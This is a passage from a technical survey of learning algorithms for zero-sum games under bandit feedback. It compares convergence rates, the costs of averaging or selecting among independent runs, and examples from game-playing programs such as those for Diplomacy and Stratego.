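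This is a large advantage over sampled feedback, where a player who explores less learns less. Here the players can make their displacements so small that they affect the gap only by order $t^{-2}$, and still learn at the same speed. This is one reason why rates under the two kinds of feedback are not comparable.

The noise comes entirely from both players moving at the same time. If they took turns, with one staying at its average while the other tried its listed points, every paired difference would be exact. A phase would then need only $n+m+1$ rounds, and the gap at round $k$ would be of order $1/k$ for fixed dimensions. But the players would have to agree on an order and know both dimensions, whereas Maiti and colleagues assume that neither player knows even the dimension of the other's set. Much of the difference between $1/k$ and their rate of $k^{-1/4}$ is therefore due to the lack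 of coordination.

### Concentration within a phase

Let $\bar\theta_t$ be the vector of payoffs against the column player's mean strategy in phase $t$. Maiti and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{x}\big|x^\top(\hat\theta_t-\bar\theta_t)\big|\le 48\sqrt{n^3/t^3}\Big)\ge1-\frac{\delta}{4t^2},$$

where the maximum is over the row player's whole set. Over all phases and both players, the failure probabilities add up to less than $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every estimate in the run is accurate.

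A single paired difference has the right mean but can be far off in any given run. A learner that updates after each one, like that of Dong and colleagues, therefore depends on errors cancelling in expectation. The players here average about $t^3$ noisy observations in each phase before updating, so by concentration the errors mostly cancel within a single run. Once the estimates are accurate, the rest of the proof uses no probability.

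The inner algorithm is an optimistic version of regularised learning:

$$\tilde x_{t+1}=\arg\max_x\Big\{x^\top\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^t\hat u_\ell+\hat u_t\Big)-\frac1\eta\,\phi(x)\Big\},\qquad \eta=\tfrac16 .$$

The regulariser is $\phi(x)=\frac12x^\top Hx$, where the matrix $H$ describes an ellipsoid that approximates the player's set together with its mirror image. This fits the regulariser to the shape of the set. A player that can maximise linear functions over the set can compute the regulariser efficiently.

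The sum of the estimates $\hat u_\ell$ telescopes to $t\hat\theta_t$. The update therefore depends only on the two most recent phases, and errors from earlier phases affect play only through the outputs already in the average.

### How the rate follows

Let $e_t$ be the estimation error in phase $t$, measured as in the concentration bound. Because of the subtraction, it contributes $t\,e_t$, which is of order $t^{-1/2}$, to the regret. Summing these contributions over $T$ phases would give a regret of order $\sqrt T$ and a gap of order $T^{-1/2}$. The proof gets a better bound because consecutive errors partly cancel. The estimate $\hat u_t$ adds the error $t(\hat\theta_t-\bar\theta_t)$, and $\hat u_{t+1}$ subtracts the same vector. The net effect of this error is therefore proportional to how far the inner strategy moved between the two phases.

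Optimistic learning has a regret bound with a negative term for such movement. Writing $\|\cdot\|$ for the norms that fit the two sets, the sum of the regrets is at most of order

$$n^2+m^2+\ln T+\sum_{t=1}^T t^2e_t^2+\sum_{t=1}^T\|u_t-u_{t-1}\|^2-\sum_{t=1}^T\|\tilde z_t-\tilde z_{t-1}\|^2 ,$$

with suitable constants in front of the terms. Here $\tilde z_t=(\tilde x_t,\tilde y_t)$, $u_t$ collects both players' true payoff vectors, and $e_t$ covers both players' errors. An error multiplied by a movement is at most a multiple of the squared error plus a small multiple of the squared movement, and the negative term absorbs the latter. It also absorbs the changes in payoffs, because the row player's payoffs change only if the column player's inner strategy moves, and vice versa.

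What remains is the sum of $t^2e_t^2$. Each term is of order $(n^3+m^3)/t$, so the sum is of order $(n^3+m^3)\ln T$. Dividing by $T$ gives

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\bar x_T,\bar y_T)\le C\,(n^3+m^3)\,\frac{\ln T}{T}.$$

The first $T$ phases take about $\frac14T^4\ln(8T^2/\delta)$ rounds, so the phase number at round $k$ is of order $k^{1/4}$, up to logarithms. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is therefore of order $k^{-1/4}$ at every round $k$, up to logarithms and dimension factors.

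The same calculation explains the length of the phases. If phase $t$ had $t^c$ rounds, $t^2e_t^2$ would be of order $t^{2-c}$. For $c$ between 2 and 3, $T$ phases would take about $T^{c+1}$ rounds and leave a gap of order $T^{2-c}$, a rate of $k^{-(c-2)/(c+1)}$. For $c$ above 3, the gap would still be about $1/T$ and the longer phases would only slow the players down, so the best choice is $c=3$. Under sampled feedback, the players explore in only a fraction $1/t$ of the rounds, so they need $c=4$, which leads to $k^{-1/5}$.

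The gap tends to zero with probability one, including in runs outside the $1-\delta$ guarantee, even though the players choose $\delta$ in advance. The failure probabilities of the phases have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma almost every run has only finitely many inaccurate phases. The paired differences are at most 3 in absolute value, so these phases add only a finite amount to the regret, which tends to zero when divided by $T$.

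### Limits of the method

The bound contains $n^3k^{-1/4}$, so ten times as many dimensions require $10^{12}$ times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The constants are also large. Even when both sets are one-dimensional, as in matching pennies, the error terms in the proof contribute about $27{,}648\ln T$ to the regret. With $\delta=0.01$, the bound on the gap falls below 2, its largest possible value, only after more than $10^{21}$ rounds. The paper contains no experiments that would show how much of this slowness comes from the proof rather than the algorithm.

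The players must also start their phases together and use the same $\delta$, and the subtraction works only for bilinear payoffs. Maiti and colleagues leave open whether a simpler method could apply the optimistic update in every round, without phases or paired differences. They also ask what the best possible rate is under value feedback and whether the result extends to convex-concave and monotone games.

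### When players see each other's actions

The lower bounds of $t^{-1/3}$ and $t^{-1/4}$ do not apply if the players see each other's actions, because each round then gives them a sample of an entry of $A$ that they can identify, and these samples are as informative at equilibrium as anywhere else. The simplest approach is to play the equilibrium of the estimated matrix and explore uniformly with a small probability $\varepsilon$. After $t$ rounds, the players have seen each pair of actions at least about $\varepsilon^2t/d^2$ times, since both may have to explore at once, so the estimation error is of order $d/(\varepsilon\sqrt t)$. Choosing $\varepsilon$ to balance this error against the loss from exploring, $\varepsilon$, gives a gap of order $\sqrt d\,t^{-1/4}$, which Hait and colleagues prove for this baseline. To reach $t^{-1/2}$, the players have to explore more selectively.

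In bandit problems with a single player, a learner can discard actions once they look bad. Hait and colleagues show with a small example why this fails in games. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 0 | $\varepsilon$ |
| Row 3 | 0 | $-\varepsilon$ | 0 |

The pair (row 3, column 3) has a gap of $2\varepsilon$, because the row player could gain $\varepsilon$ by switching to row 2 and the column player could gain $\varepsilon$ by switching to column 2. To measure $\varepsilon$, the players have to try (row 2, column 3) or (row 3, column 2). Both pairs have a gap of $1+\varepsilon$, so a rule that discards pairs with large gaps would discard the only ones that reveal $\varepsilon$.

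Their algorithm never discards anything. It works in epochs that double in length, so the players update only about 20 times in a million rounds. At the start of epoch $s$, they estimate each entry of $A$ by its mean payoff in the previous epoch. They then play the equilibrium of the estimated game with a log-barrier regulariser,

$$x^\top\hat A_sy+\gamma_s\sum_i\ln x_i-\gamma_s\sum_j\ln y_j ,$$

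until the epoch ends. Since both players see the same actions and payoffs, each can solve this game alone. Under the strict definition, though, the method is not uncoupled.

At the regularised equilibrium, the estimated gain from switching to action $i$ is exactly

$$d\gamma_s-\frac{\gamma_s}{x_i}.$$

A rarely played action therefore has to look clearly worse than the current strategy. The estimate for such an action is also less reliable, with an error of about $\beta/\sqrt{x_i}$, where $\beta$ shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$. But $\gamma_s/x_i$ grows faster than this error as $x_i$ shrinks. Leaving aside factors of $d$, the true gain is at most

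$$d\gamma_s-\frac{\gamma_s}{x_i}+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{x_i}}\le d\gamma_s+\frac{\beta^2}{4\gamma_s}.$$

With $\gamma_s$ also of order $t^{-1/2}$, no action offers a gain of more than order $t^{-1/2}$, however rarely the player uses it. This calculation assumes $x_i$ is the same in two consecutive epochs. The hardest part of the proof is showing that no probability rises by more than a factor of $16d$ from one epoch to the next.

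This gives the high-probability bound of order $d^2t^{-1/2}$, but the prescribed regulariser is strong. With two actions per player and $\delta=0.01$, $\gamma_s$ is still 0.94 at the millionth round, almost as large as the largest payoff. In simulations of two security games with up to 61 actions for a player, the algorithm had a smaller gap over ten million rounds, averaged over ten runs, than the uniform-exploration baseline and four methods that ignore the opponent's actions, including the running-average method of Cai and colleagues.

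### Reweighting instead of subtracting

Zhang returned to running averages and used the observed actions to avoid the noisy subtraction. Suppose the column player of matching pennies plays heads with probability 0.6, its running average, while its inner strategy plays heads with probability 0.3. The row player multiplies its payoff by $0.3/0.6=0.5$ when it sees heads and by $0.7/0.4=1.75$ when it sees tails. Its mean payoff for playing heads is then $0.6\times0.5-0.4\times1.75=-0.4$, as the subtraction gave. The row player can recompute the column player's inner strategy from what both have observed.

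This estimate does not multiply errors by $t$, so the players can update in every round. It becomes noisy when the inner strategy favours an action that the running average rarely uses. In such rounds the players give the new inner strategies less weight in the average, and their update also lowers the probability of these actions. Each phase of the algorithm starts from the previous phase's average, and with high probability the gap never rises more than 25% above the level guaranteed at the start of the phase.

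The resulting rate of $\sqrt{d/t}$ is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and each round takes about $d$ operations. As with the other methods, the theoretical constants are far from practical. With two actions per player and $\delta=0.01$, the first phase alone lasts more than seven million rounds.

### Best responses, pure equilibria and sequential games

The inner update of Maiti and colleagues is close to a smoothed best reply to the opponent's current strategy, and the running average moves a small step towards it. Cai and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues, in papers from 2023 and 2024, with an expected-gap rate of $T^{-1/8}$ under sampled feedback for learners based directly on smoothed best replies. This is slower than the $t^{-1/3}$ of Simultaneous Explore or Exploit, but that algorithm requires a shared random number.

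Games with a pure equilibrium are easier. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves last-iterate convergence for them. According to Hait and colleagues, the rate is $t^{-1/2}$ if the pure equilibrium is unique, but the constants depend on the game and can be arbitrarily large. Zhang describes the guarantee as holding in expectation, a limitation that matters less for a single pure equilibrium than for a mixed one.

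*Learning Imperfect Information Extensive-form Games with Last-iterate Convergence under Bandit Feedback* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proves a convergence rate of $k^{-1/8}$ after $k$ plays of a sequential game with hidden information, such as poker. Its algorithm weights an entropy regulariser by artificial transition probabilities so that an approximate update can be computed efficiently. The log-barrier method of Fiegel and colleagues converges faster in these games, at $t^{-1/4}$, but its updates take a lot of computation.

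The table compares the main algorithms for matrix games and convex sets, leaving out logarithmic and dimension factors. "Common phases" means the players must start together and follow the same schedule.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Guarantee | Every round? | Coordination | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy mirror descent, Cai and colleagues (2023) | Sampled | High probability | Yes | None | $t^{-1/8}$ |
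| The same in expectation | Sampled | $L^2$ norm of the gap | Yes | None | $t^{-1/6}$ |
| Ellipsoidal estimates, Dong and colleagues | Value | Expected gap, judging from the proof | No | None | $T^{-1/6}$ |
| Simultaneous Explore or Exploit, Fiegel and colleagues | Sampled | Expected gap | Yes | Shared random number | $t^{-1/3}$ |
| Uncoupled Regularized EXP3, Fiegel and colleagues | Sampled | $L^2$ norm of the gap | No | None | $T^{-1/4}$ |
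| The same with gradual doubling | Sampled | $L^2$ norm of the gap | Yes | Shared random number | $t^{-1/4}$ |
| Log-barrier mirror descent, Fiegel and colleagues | Sampled | High probability | Yes | None | $t^{-1/4}$ |
| Running average, Cai and colleagues | Gradient | Certain, as nothing is random | Yes | Common start | $t^{-1}$ |
| Running average with estimation phases, Cai and colleagues | Sampled | High probability | Yes | Common phases | $t^{-1/5}$ |
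| Running average with paired differences, Maiti and colleagues | Value | High probability | Yes | Common phases | $t^{-1/4}$ |
| Estimated log-barrier game, Hait and colleagues | Sampled, with opponent's actions | High probability | Yes | Common phases | $t^{-1/2}$ |
| Running average with reweighting, Zhang | Sampled, with opponent's actions | High probability | Yes | Common phases | $t^{-1/2}$ |

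## What several independent runs can recover and what they cost

Maiti and colleagues object to expected-strategy guarantees partly because players may need several runs to learn an equilibrium, but they do not calculate how many. The number depends on how the players use the runs. They can average the final strategies, keep only the best run, or store every run and secretly draw one for each play. Averaging and secret drawing work with any expected-strategy guarantee, but keeping the best run requires an expected-gap guarantee.

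### Averaging the final strategies

Suppose $N$ independent runs all stop at round $T$, and let $\hat x$ and $\hat y$ be the averages of their final strategies. The row player has $n$ actions and the column player has $m$. The payoff of row action $i$ against $\hat y$ is the mean of $N$ independent numbers between −1 and 1, one from each run, and its expected value is the payoff of action $i$ against $\mathbb E[y_T]$. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far such a mean strays from its expected value, gives

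$$\Pr\Big((A\hat y)_i-(A\,\mathbb E[y_T])_i>\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)\le e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

The same bound applies to each column action against $\hat x$, with the sign reversed. If none of these $n+m$ payoffs is off by more than $\varepsilon/2$ in the harmful direction, the gap of $(\hat x,\hat y)$ exceeds the gap of the expected strategies by at most $\varepsilon$. By adding up the failure probabilities, we find that this happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

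$$N\ge\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{n+m}{\delta}.$$

In matching pennies with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 3,500 runs. With 100 actions per player it rises only to about 6,600, because the bound depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm. Accuracy has a larger effect, since $\varepsilon=0.01$ takes 100 times as many runs as $\varepsilon=0.1$. If the players choose points from convex sets, the bound has to hold for infinitely many alternative strategies, and a standard covering argument gives a number of runs proportional to the dimension. Correlation between the two players within a run doesn't matter, because each payoff in the argument depends on only one player's strategies.

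The bound can require more runs than necessary. If independent fair coin flips decide whether each player of matching pennies ends each run at heads or tails, averaging about 1,000 runs brings the gap of the averaged strategies below 0.1 with probability 95%. Fewer runs are needed when they differ less. If each player's probability of heads is instead 0.45 or 0.55, as after one update of multiplicative weights, ten runs are enough.

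### The total number of rounds

Each run must also last long enough for the expected strategies to approach equilibrium. For value feedback, *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, by Dong and colleagues, has a rate of $T^{-1/6}$ for linear costs. Maiti and colleagues read this as an expected-strategy guarantee. On that reading, and ignoring constants, logarithms and dimension factors, each run needs $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rounds to reach a gap of $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon^{-2}$ runs need $\varepsilon^{-8}$ rounds in total. Maiti and colleagues' own method has a single-run rate of $k^{-1/4}$ under the same feedback, so it needs $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds.

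If the gap of the expected strategies shrinks like $T^{-a}$, averaging over runs takes $\varepsilon^{-(2+1/a)}$ rounds in total. The table compares several cases.

| Procedure | Total rounds | For a gap of 0.1 | For a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over runs, expected-strategy rate $T^{-1/6}$ | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | $10^8$ | $10^{16}$ |
| Average over runs, expected-strategy rate $T^{-1/2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |
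| One run, last iterate at rate $T^{-1/4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $10^4$ | $10^8$ |
| One run, average over rounds at rate $T^{-1/2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | $10^4$ |

The best possible rate for expected strategies in matrix games with sampled feedback is $T^{-1/2}$, and the construction that restarts Exp3-IX at random times achieves it. Even at this rate, averaging over runs takes about as many total rounds to reach a given accuracy as a single run that converges at $T^{-1/4}$. Fiegel and colleagues cite a $t^{-1/2}$ rate for averaging over the rounds of one Exp3-IX run, which needs fewer rounds than either. Players who only want a good pair of strategies at the end therefore have little reason to average over runs.

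Running the 3,500 runs in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total number of samples. With enough machines, they all finish in the time one of them takes. At the $T^{-1/6}$ rate, each still needs $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rounds, or a million for a gap of 0.1, compared with 10,000 for the single run.

The dimension could reverse this comparison. If both sets have dimension $d$, and the size of the sets and the slopes of the payoffs stay fixed, the bound of Dong and colleagues grows like $d^{3/2}$ and that of Maiti and colleagues like $d^3$. Solving for the number of rounds raises these factors to the sixth and fourth powers, respectively. Averaging gains another factor of $d$ from the number of runs, so it needs about $d^{10}\varepsilon^{-8}$ rounds in total, compared with about $d^{12}\varepsilon^{-4}$ for the single run. Averaging therefore needs fewer rounds only above about 100 dimensions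 for a gap of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and above 10,000 dimensions for a gap of 0.01.

All these totals come from upper bounds, so they show how the theorems' guarantees compare, not how fast the algorithms actually are. The constants in the single-run bound are so large that we can't tell from the theorems which method would reach a gap of 0.1 first in a real game.

### Keeping the best run

Suppose the expected gap at round $T$ is at most $\varepsilon$. By Markov's inequality, the gap of a given run exceeds $2\varepsilon$ with probability at most one half. The probability that the gaps of $k$ independent runs all exceed $2\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $2^{-k}$, which is about 0.001 for ten runs.

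Selection gives this assurance with ten times as many rounds. To get the same assurance about a single run from Markov's inequality, the players would need an expected gap about 500 times smaller. At a rate of $t^{-1/3}$, that would take more than 100 million times as many rounds.

Selection requires measuring each run's gap. Players who can't do this can still average the runs, and by convexity the gap of the result is at most the average gap. A Chernoff bound shows that the average gap of $N$ runs exceeds $2\varepsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-N\varepsilon/6}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and a failure probability of 0.001, averaging takes about 415 runs, roughly 40 times as many as selection.

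If the players know the payoff matrix, they can compute a gap directly, but then they could also solve the game without learning. Otherwise they have to estimate the gap by holding the strategies of a finished run fixed and playing every action against them. In matching pennies, estimating the gaps of ten runs to within 0.1, with a total failure probability of 0.001, takes about 360,000 plays by Hoeffding's inequality. The number of plays grows like $\varepsilon^{-2}$, which is slower than the $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds that learning takes at a convergence rate of $t^{-1/3}$.

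The players also have to share their results. When the row player tries its actions against the column player's fixed strategy, it learns how exploitable that strategy is, but to choose among its own strategies, it needs to know what the column player could gain against each of them. In a zero-sum game, the gap is the sum of one part that depends only on $x$ and another that depends only on $y$, so the players can combine the best $x$ from one run with the best $y$ from another.

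Picking the best of several runs does not work under an expected-strategy guarantee alone. In the coin-flip example, every run has a gap of 2, so the best of a thousand runs also has a gap of 2.

Mixing several runs with suitable weights can work when choosing one run does not. After seven runs of the coin-flip example, there is a 97% chance that each player has played both heads and tails, and players who notice this can mix the two evenly. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general version, the double oracle method, which finds an equilibrium of the small game in which players choose among stored strategies. This equilibrium is safe only against the stored strategies, so the method has to keep adding best responses from the full game.

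For larger games, the computation needed to measure a gap varies greatly. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes the exact gap in about 30 to 90 seconds for five games with roughly 6 million to 27 million decision points. One of them is 3×3 Dark Hex, a connection game in which the players don't see each other's moves. PSRO, a training method based on double oracle, found an equilibrium of this game with some random seeds but not with others. Each seed gives a separate run, so a developer could keep one that succeeded.

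Averaging the seeds would be worse here because the first player in 3×3 Dark Hex has a strategy that always wins. No run can do better than that, so the other runs can't offset the losses of the failed ones.

When the exact calculation takes too much computation, researchers train new opponents to exploit the finished strategies. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) trained ten such opponents for each player's seat and used the most successful one. Each opponent took 3,000 gradient steps, so evaluating one pair of strategies took 60,000 steps, while training the strategies took at most 30,000 minibatches. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) trained 27 opponents to plot one curve, one for each of nine checkpoints per seed, with three seeds. Each opponent took 200 million to 400 million samples, for a total of between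 5 billion and 11 billion.

This measurement gives only a lower bound on the gap, because a trained opponent may miss the best reply. This is a particular problem when choosing among runs, since the run that looks best may be one whose weaknesses the opponent failed to find. Developers can reduce this risk by retesting the chosen run against new opponents.

### Drawing a stored run in secret

A player can also use the average of the stored strategies without computing it. If the row player draws one of the $N$ runs at random and then draws an action from that run's final strategy, the action has distribution $\hat x$. An opponent who knows all the stored strategies, but not which one the player drew, can gain no more than they could against $\hat x$.

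The player needs to draw a new run for every play. In the coin-flip example, suppose the row player draws a run that always shows heads and keeps it for 100 plays. The column player sees heads once, switches to tails and wins the other 99.

This method is useful mainly when the strategies are neural networks, which are hard to average. In a matrix game, the average is a short list of probabilities. The networks of Rudolph and colleagues have three layers of 512 units, so 3,500 of them would contain nearly two billion weights between these layers alone. Storing those weights would take modest resources, and training the networks would take far more.

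If the player can do a new run for each play, it doesn't need stored runs. Each play then uses a new draw of $x_T$, so an opponent who can't observe the run faces exactly $\mathbb E[x_T]$. There is no sampling error to reduce, so one run per play replaces the 3,500 runs.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move simultaneously, in the no-press version, where players cannot talk to each other. Before each move, the program simulates learners that use regret matching, a no-regret method that chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. It then draws its move from the final strategy, although the theory covers only the average strategy over rounds.

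The final strategy is often almost pure, so opponents could easily exploit it if they knew it, but it depends on a random seed that they do not know. Gray and colleagues conjectured that the average of the final strategies over all seeds has low exploitability, and tested this on two Diplomacy positions and two random matrix games with payoffs between 0 and 1. They ran 256 rounds of regret matching with 1,024 seeds for each position and 10,000 for each matrix game. The table shows the exploitability of the results. Gray and colleagues define exploitability as a sum over players in one place and as an average in another, so for the matrix games it is either the gap or half the gap.

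| Strategy | Diplomacy, first turn | Diplomacy, second turn | 10×10 matrix | 100×100 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final strategy of one run | 0.0088 | 0.058 | 0.478 | 0.706 |
| Average over rounds of one run | 0.00065 | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.225 |
| Final strategies averaged over runs | 0.00038 | 0.0077 | 0.019 | 0.063 |
| Averages over rounds, averaged over runs | 0.00027 | 0.0074 | 0.035 | 0.092 |

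Averaging the final strategies over runs reduced their exploitability by a factor of 7 to 25. This is evidence that errors cancel across runs, because random matrices lack the symmetry that makes the expected strategies trivially correct in matching pennies. But in the 100×100 game, the limited number of seeds accounts for at most about 0.04 of the measured exploitability of 0.063 (by Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence), so the expected strategies were still some distance from equilibrium after 256 rounds.

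Averaging many runs would be a wasteful way to compute an equilibrium. The 10,000 runs of the 10×10 game took 2.56 million rounds in total. If the exploitability of the average over rounds shrinks like $T^{-1/2}$, one run of that length would bring it from 0.078 to about 0.0008, far below 0.019. But the program can play the average over runs without computing it. Only measuring that average requires many runs, and Gray and colleagues estimate that this takes about 1,024 times as much computation as measuring a single run. At two minutes per search, 1,024 searches of one position take about 34 hours.

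Their argument relies on the opponents taking no part in the simulated runs. When players learn by playing each other, each receives payoffs throughout the run that depend on the other's strategies. A private seed then gives less protection, because an opponent can estimate a player's current strategy from what it has seen.

To play the average of several runs' strategies in a game with several moves, a player has to draw one run at the start and follow it to the end. Suppose the player first decides whether to continue and, if so, chooses left or right. The strategy from run 1 always continues and then goes left, while the strategy from run 2 continues 10% of the time and then goes right. If the player draws one of the two with equal probability at the start, it goes left in 50% of games and right in 5%, so it goes left in 91% of the games in which it continues. If it drew again before the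 second move, it would go left and right equally often, which does not match the average.

Kuhn's theorem shows that, in general, drawing a strategy at the start has the same effect as some single strategy that randomises separately at each decision, provided the player never forgets what it has seen and done. Computing that strategy requires weighting each run by how likely its own choices are to lead to the decision, as was done for the 91% figure. Rudolph and colleagues express this average in the sequence form, which represents a strategy by the probabilities of whole sequences of the player's own moves. Payoffs are linear in these probabilities, so the convexity arguments for matrix games still apply.

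The formula for the number of runs becomes much less useful because its logarithm now contains the number of complete plans a rival could follow, which grows exponentially with the number of decision points. With six million decision points divided between two players and two options at each, the formula requires more than a billion runs to limit the gap increase to 0.1. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the simple argument does not prove this.

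### Conditions for restarting

All three uses assume that the players can restart the same game. In Dong and colleagues' market example, weather and holidays affect prices, so firms that restarted learning would face a different game. The average of their final strategies would then combine strategies learned in different games.

The opponent has to restart as well, because the expected strategy $\mathbb E[x_T]$ is a mean over runs in which both players begin without experience. If only the row player resets, its second run begins against an opponent who has already learned, and its final strategy has a different distribution. Uncoupled players cannot make each other discard what they have learned. Each restart also returns the players to the early rounds, when they are usually most exploitable, so 3,500 runs would repeat those rounds 3,500 times.

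The runs must also use independent random numbers. If they all have the same seed and starting point, they repeat the same run. Partial sharing is harder to notice. For example, if a developer reuses the players' shared random number from Simultaneous Explore or Exploit in every run, all the runs explore in the same rounds. If round $T$ is one of those rounds, every run ends on an exploratory strategy, and neither Markov's inequality nor the count of $2^{-k}$ applies across the runs.

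If a developer stops each run when its strategies look good, the average across runs no longer estimates the expected strategy at any fixed round.

Self-play in a simulator can meet all these conditions, because one developer controls both players and the game. But the developer can usually also store the strategies from earlier rounds and average them, which takes fewer rounds in total (see the table of total rounds).

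### How much runs differ in practice

Rudolph and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest comparison of this kind. They trained seven algorithms on five games, with 50 settings per combination and three seeds per setting, then retrained the five best settings for each combination with ten new seeds. The 7,000 runs, each 10 million steps long, took more than 345,000 hours of processor time, or about 49 hours per run. At that rate, an average over 3,500 runs would take more than 170,000 hours.

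Holeček and Lisý report how much the gap varied across ten seeds. The table shows their end-of-training results for Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids. Magnetic mirror descent and Regularized Nash Dynamics both use regularisation to keep the strategies from cycling. NashDreamer adds a learned model of the game, in which the players can practise.

| Method | Mean gap | Two standard deviations |
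|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.732 | 0.075 |
| Regularized Nash Dynamics | 0.356 | 0.291 |
| Regularized Nash Dynamics, reusing old data | 0.499 | 0.074 |
| NashDreamer with Regularized Nash Dynamics | 0.168 | 0.139 |

These gaps are lower bounds measured with trained opponents. Regularized Nash Dynamics had a smaller mean gap without reused data than with it, but the gap varied about four times as much between runs. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed, about one in six runs without reused data would have a larger gap than a run with it. The best of ten runs without reused data would have a gap of about 0.13 on average, which is less than NashDreamer's mean of 0.168 but takes ten times the training. Some of this variation probably comes from the networks' random starting weights, whereas the theorems usually fix the starting strategies.

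Such results usually give no direct information about the expected strategies, because the mean of the gaps over seeds estimates the expected gap, not the gap of the expected strategies. To estimate that second gap, researchers have to average the strategies over seeds and then compute the gap of the average, as Gray and colleagues did.

The gaps of individual runs can fall in a narrow range and still be far from the gap of the expected strategy. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes an algorithm for games such as poker and Scotland Yard, reports the minimum, mean and maximum exploitability over 50 seeds and treats a narrow range as a sign that these values accurately estimate the true exploitability. That is reasonable if the opponent knows the seed. In the coin-flip example, however, the minimum, mean and maximum gap are all 2, even though an opponent cannot exploit a player who secretly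 draws a new seed for each game.

The choice of test game can also hide the difference. Dong and colleagues repeated their experiments with five seeds, and one of their games has the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},$$

where the row player minimises and the column player maximises. The first row is always better for the row player and the second column is always better for the column player. The only equilibrium is therefore pure, so errors cannot cancel around it and the experiment cannot show which kind of guarantee the algorithm has.

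The software of Rudolph and colleagues already converts strategies to sequence form, so a researcher could run a direct test by averaging the strategies from the ten seeds of one setting and computing the gap of the result in another minute or so. Ten seeds are too few to show that the expected strategies are at equilibrium, since the average of ten runs in the coin-flip example still has a gap of about 0.5. But each run has a gap of 2, so averaging even ten seeds would show much of the error cancelling.

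## Who needs the realised run to converge

A developer who trains strategies in a simulator can restart the game as often as the budget allows, but most other learners cannot. Maiti and colleagues list pricing, routing and resource allocation among the applications of their setting. A seller or network operator goes through only one run, and its financial results depend on that run alone.

### Learners with a single history

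Suppose two shops compete for a fixed number of customers, and each week both choose one of two products to discount. The larger shop gains customers if the choices match, and the smaller shop gains them if the choices differ, as in matching pennies. If both follow Cross's rule with equal step sizes, each eventually settles on one product and discounts it every week. The expected strategies are at equilibrium, but one shop loses nearly every week. A chain that competes independently in 1,000 towns would come close to breaking even, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 in its average weekly payoff per town, but the owner of a single shop has no other towns to offset the losses.

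An owner who cares only about total profit needs a guarantee about the realised run but does not need the strategies to converge. In a zero-sum game, the best fixed strategy in hindsight earns on average at least the value of the game per round. A player with regret $R_T$ therefore averages at least the value minus $R_T/T$ per round, whatever the opponent does. A regret bound that holds with high probability is enough to give this guarantee for the realised run.

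Convergence matters more to a player who also wants to avoid missing opportunities along the way. Dynamic regret measures these missed gains, and Cai and colleagues point out that only anytime guarantees limit it for each player. For their running averages, with gradient feedback and two actions per player, the gap is at most about $5.5/t$, which adds up to about 79 over a million rounds for both players together.

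This requires both players to use the method, because no learner can keep its dynamic regret low against every opponent. If the column player in matching pennies chooses heads or tails by a coin toss each round, the best reply to each choice earns 1, while the row player earns 0 on average.

An algorithm with a stronger convergence guarantee can have a larger total loss. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the gaps over a million rounds add up to about 42,000 at the $t^{-1/4}$ rate of log-barrier mirror descent, but only about 15,000 at the $t^{-1/3}$ rate of Simultaneous Explore or Exploit. That total is of this order in nearly every run because the number of exploration rounds hardly varies. Players who can share a random number may therefore lose less with an algorithm whose strategies never settle. An expected-strategy guarantee does not limit dynamic regret. For example, once the two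 shops have settled on their products, their gap is close to 2 every week.

### Opponents who can watch

An opponent can often learn a lot about the realised strategy from a few earlier actions. Suppose a learning rule for matching pennies leaves the row player choosing heads with probability 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.1 in the rest. A column player who knows this but has not seen the row player act can only break even on average. After seeing one action, they can bet that the row player will repeat it, which wins 0.64 a round on average. After three actions they can win 0.76, close to the 0.8 they could win if they knew the strategy exactly.

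Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, gave a human opponent the chance to look for weaknesses in a fixed strategy. Their program Ataraxos plays Stratego, a board game in which the players hide the types of their pieces. Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against it over three weeks. He knew that the program would not adapt and had time to prepare between games, but won only one game, drew four and lost 15. The result is indirect evidence that the trained strategy is hard to exploit, though 20 games may be too few for a person to find its weaknesses. Niemeijer could have exploited an obvious weakness in this strategy even if other training runs might have produced the opposite weakness.

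*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that played 1,147 rated games in two months on the public ladder of a strategy game and won 82.5% of them. Opponents can also study such a program together by exchanging recordings, even if each of them plays it only once.

### Strategies stored as neural networks

Fiegel and colleagues note that neural networks are hard to average, which is a computational reason for wanting the last iterate to converge. Averaging the networks' parameters can produce completely different behaviour.

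Suppose a card player can bet or fold after seeing a high card ($s=1$) or a low card ($s=-1$). A small network with two hidden units sets the probability of betting:

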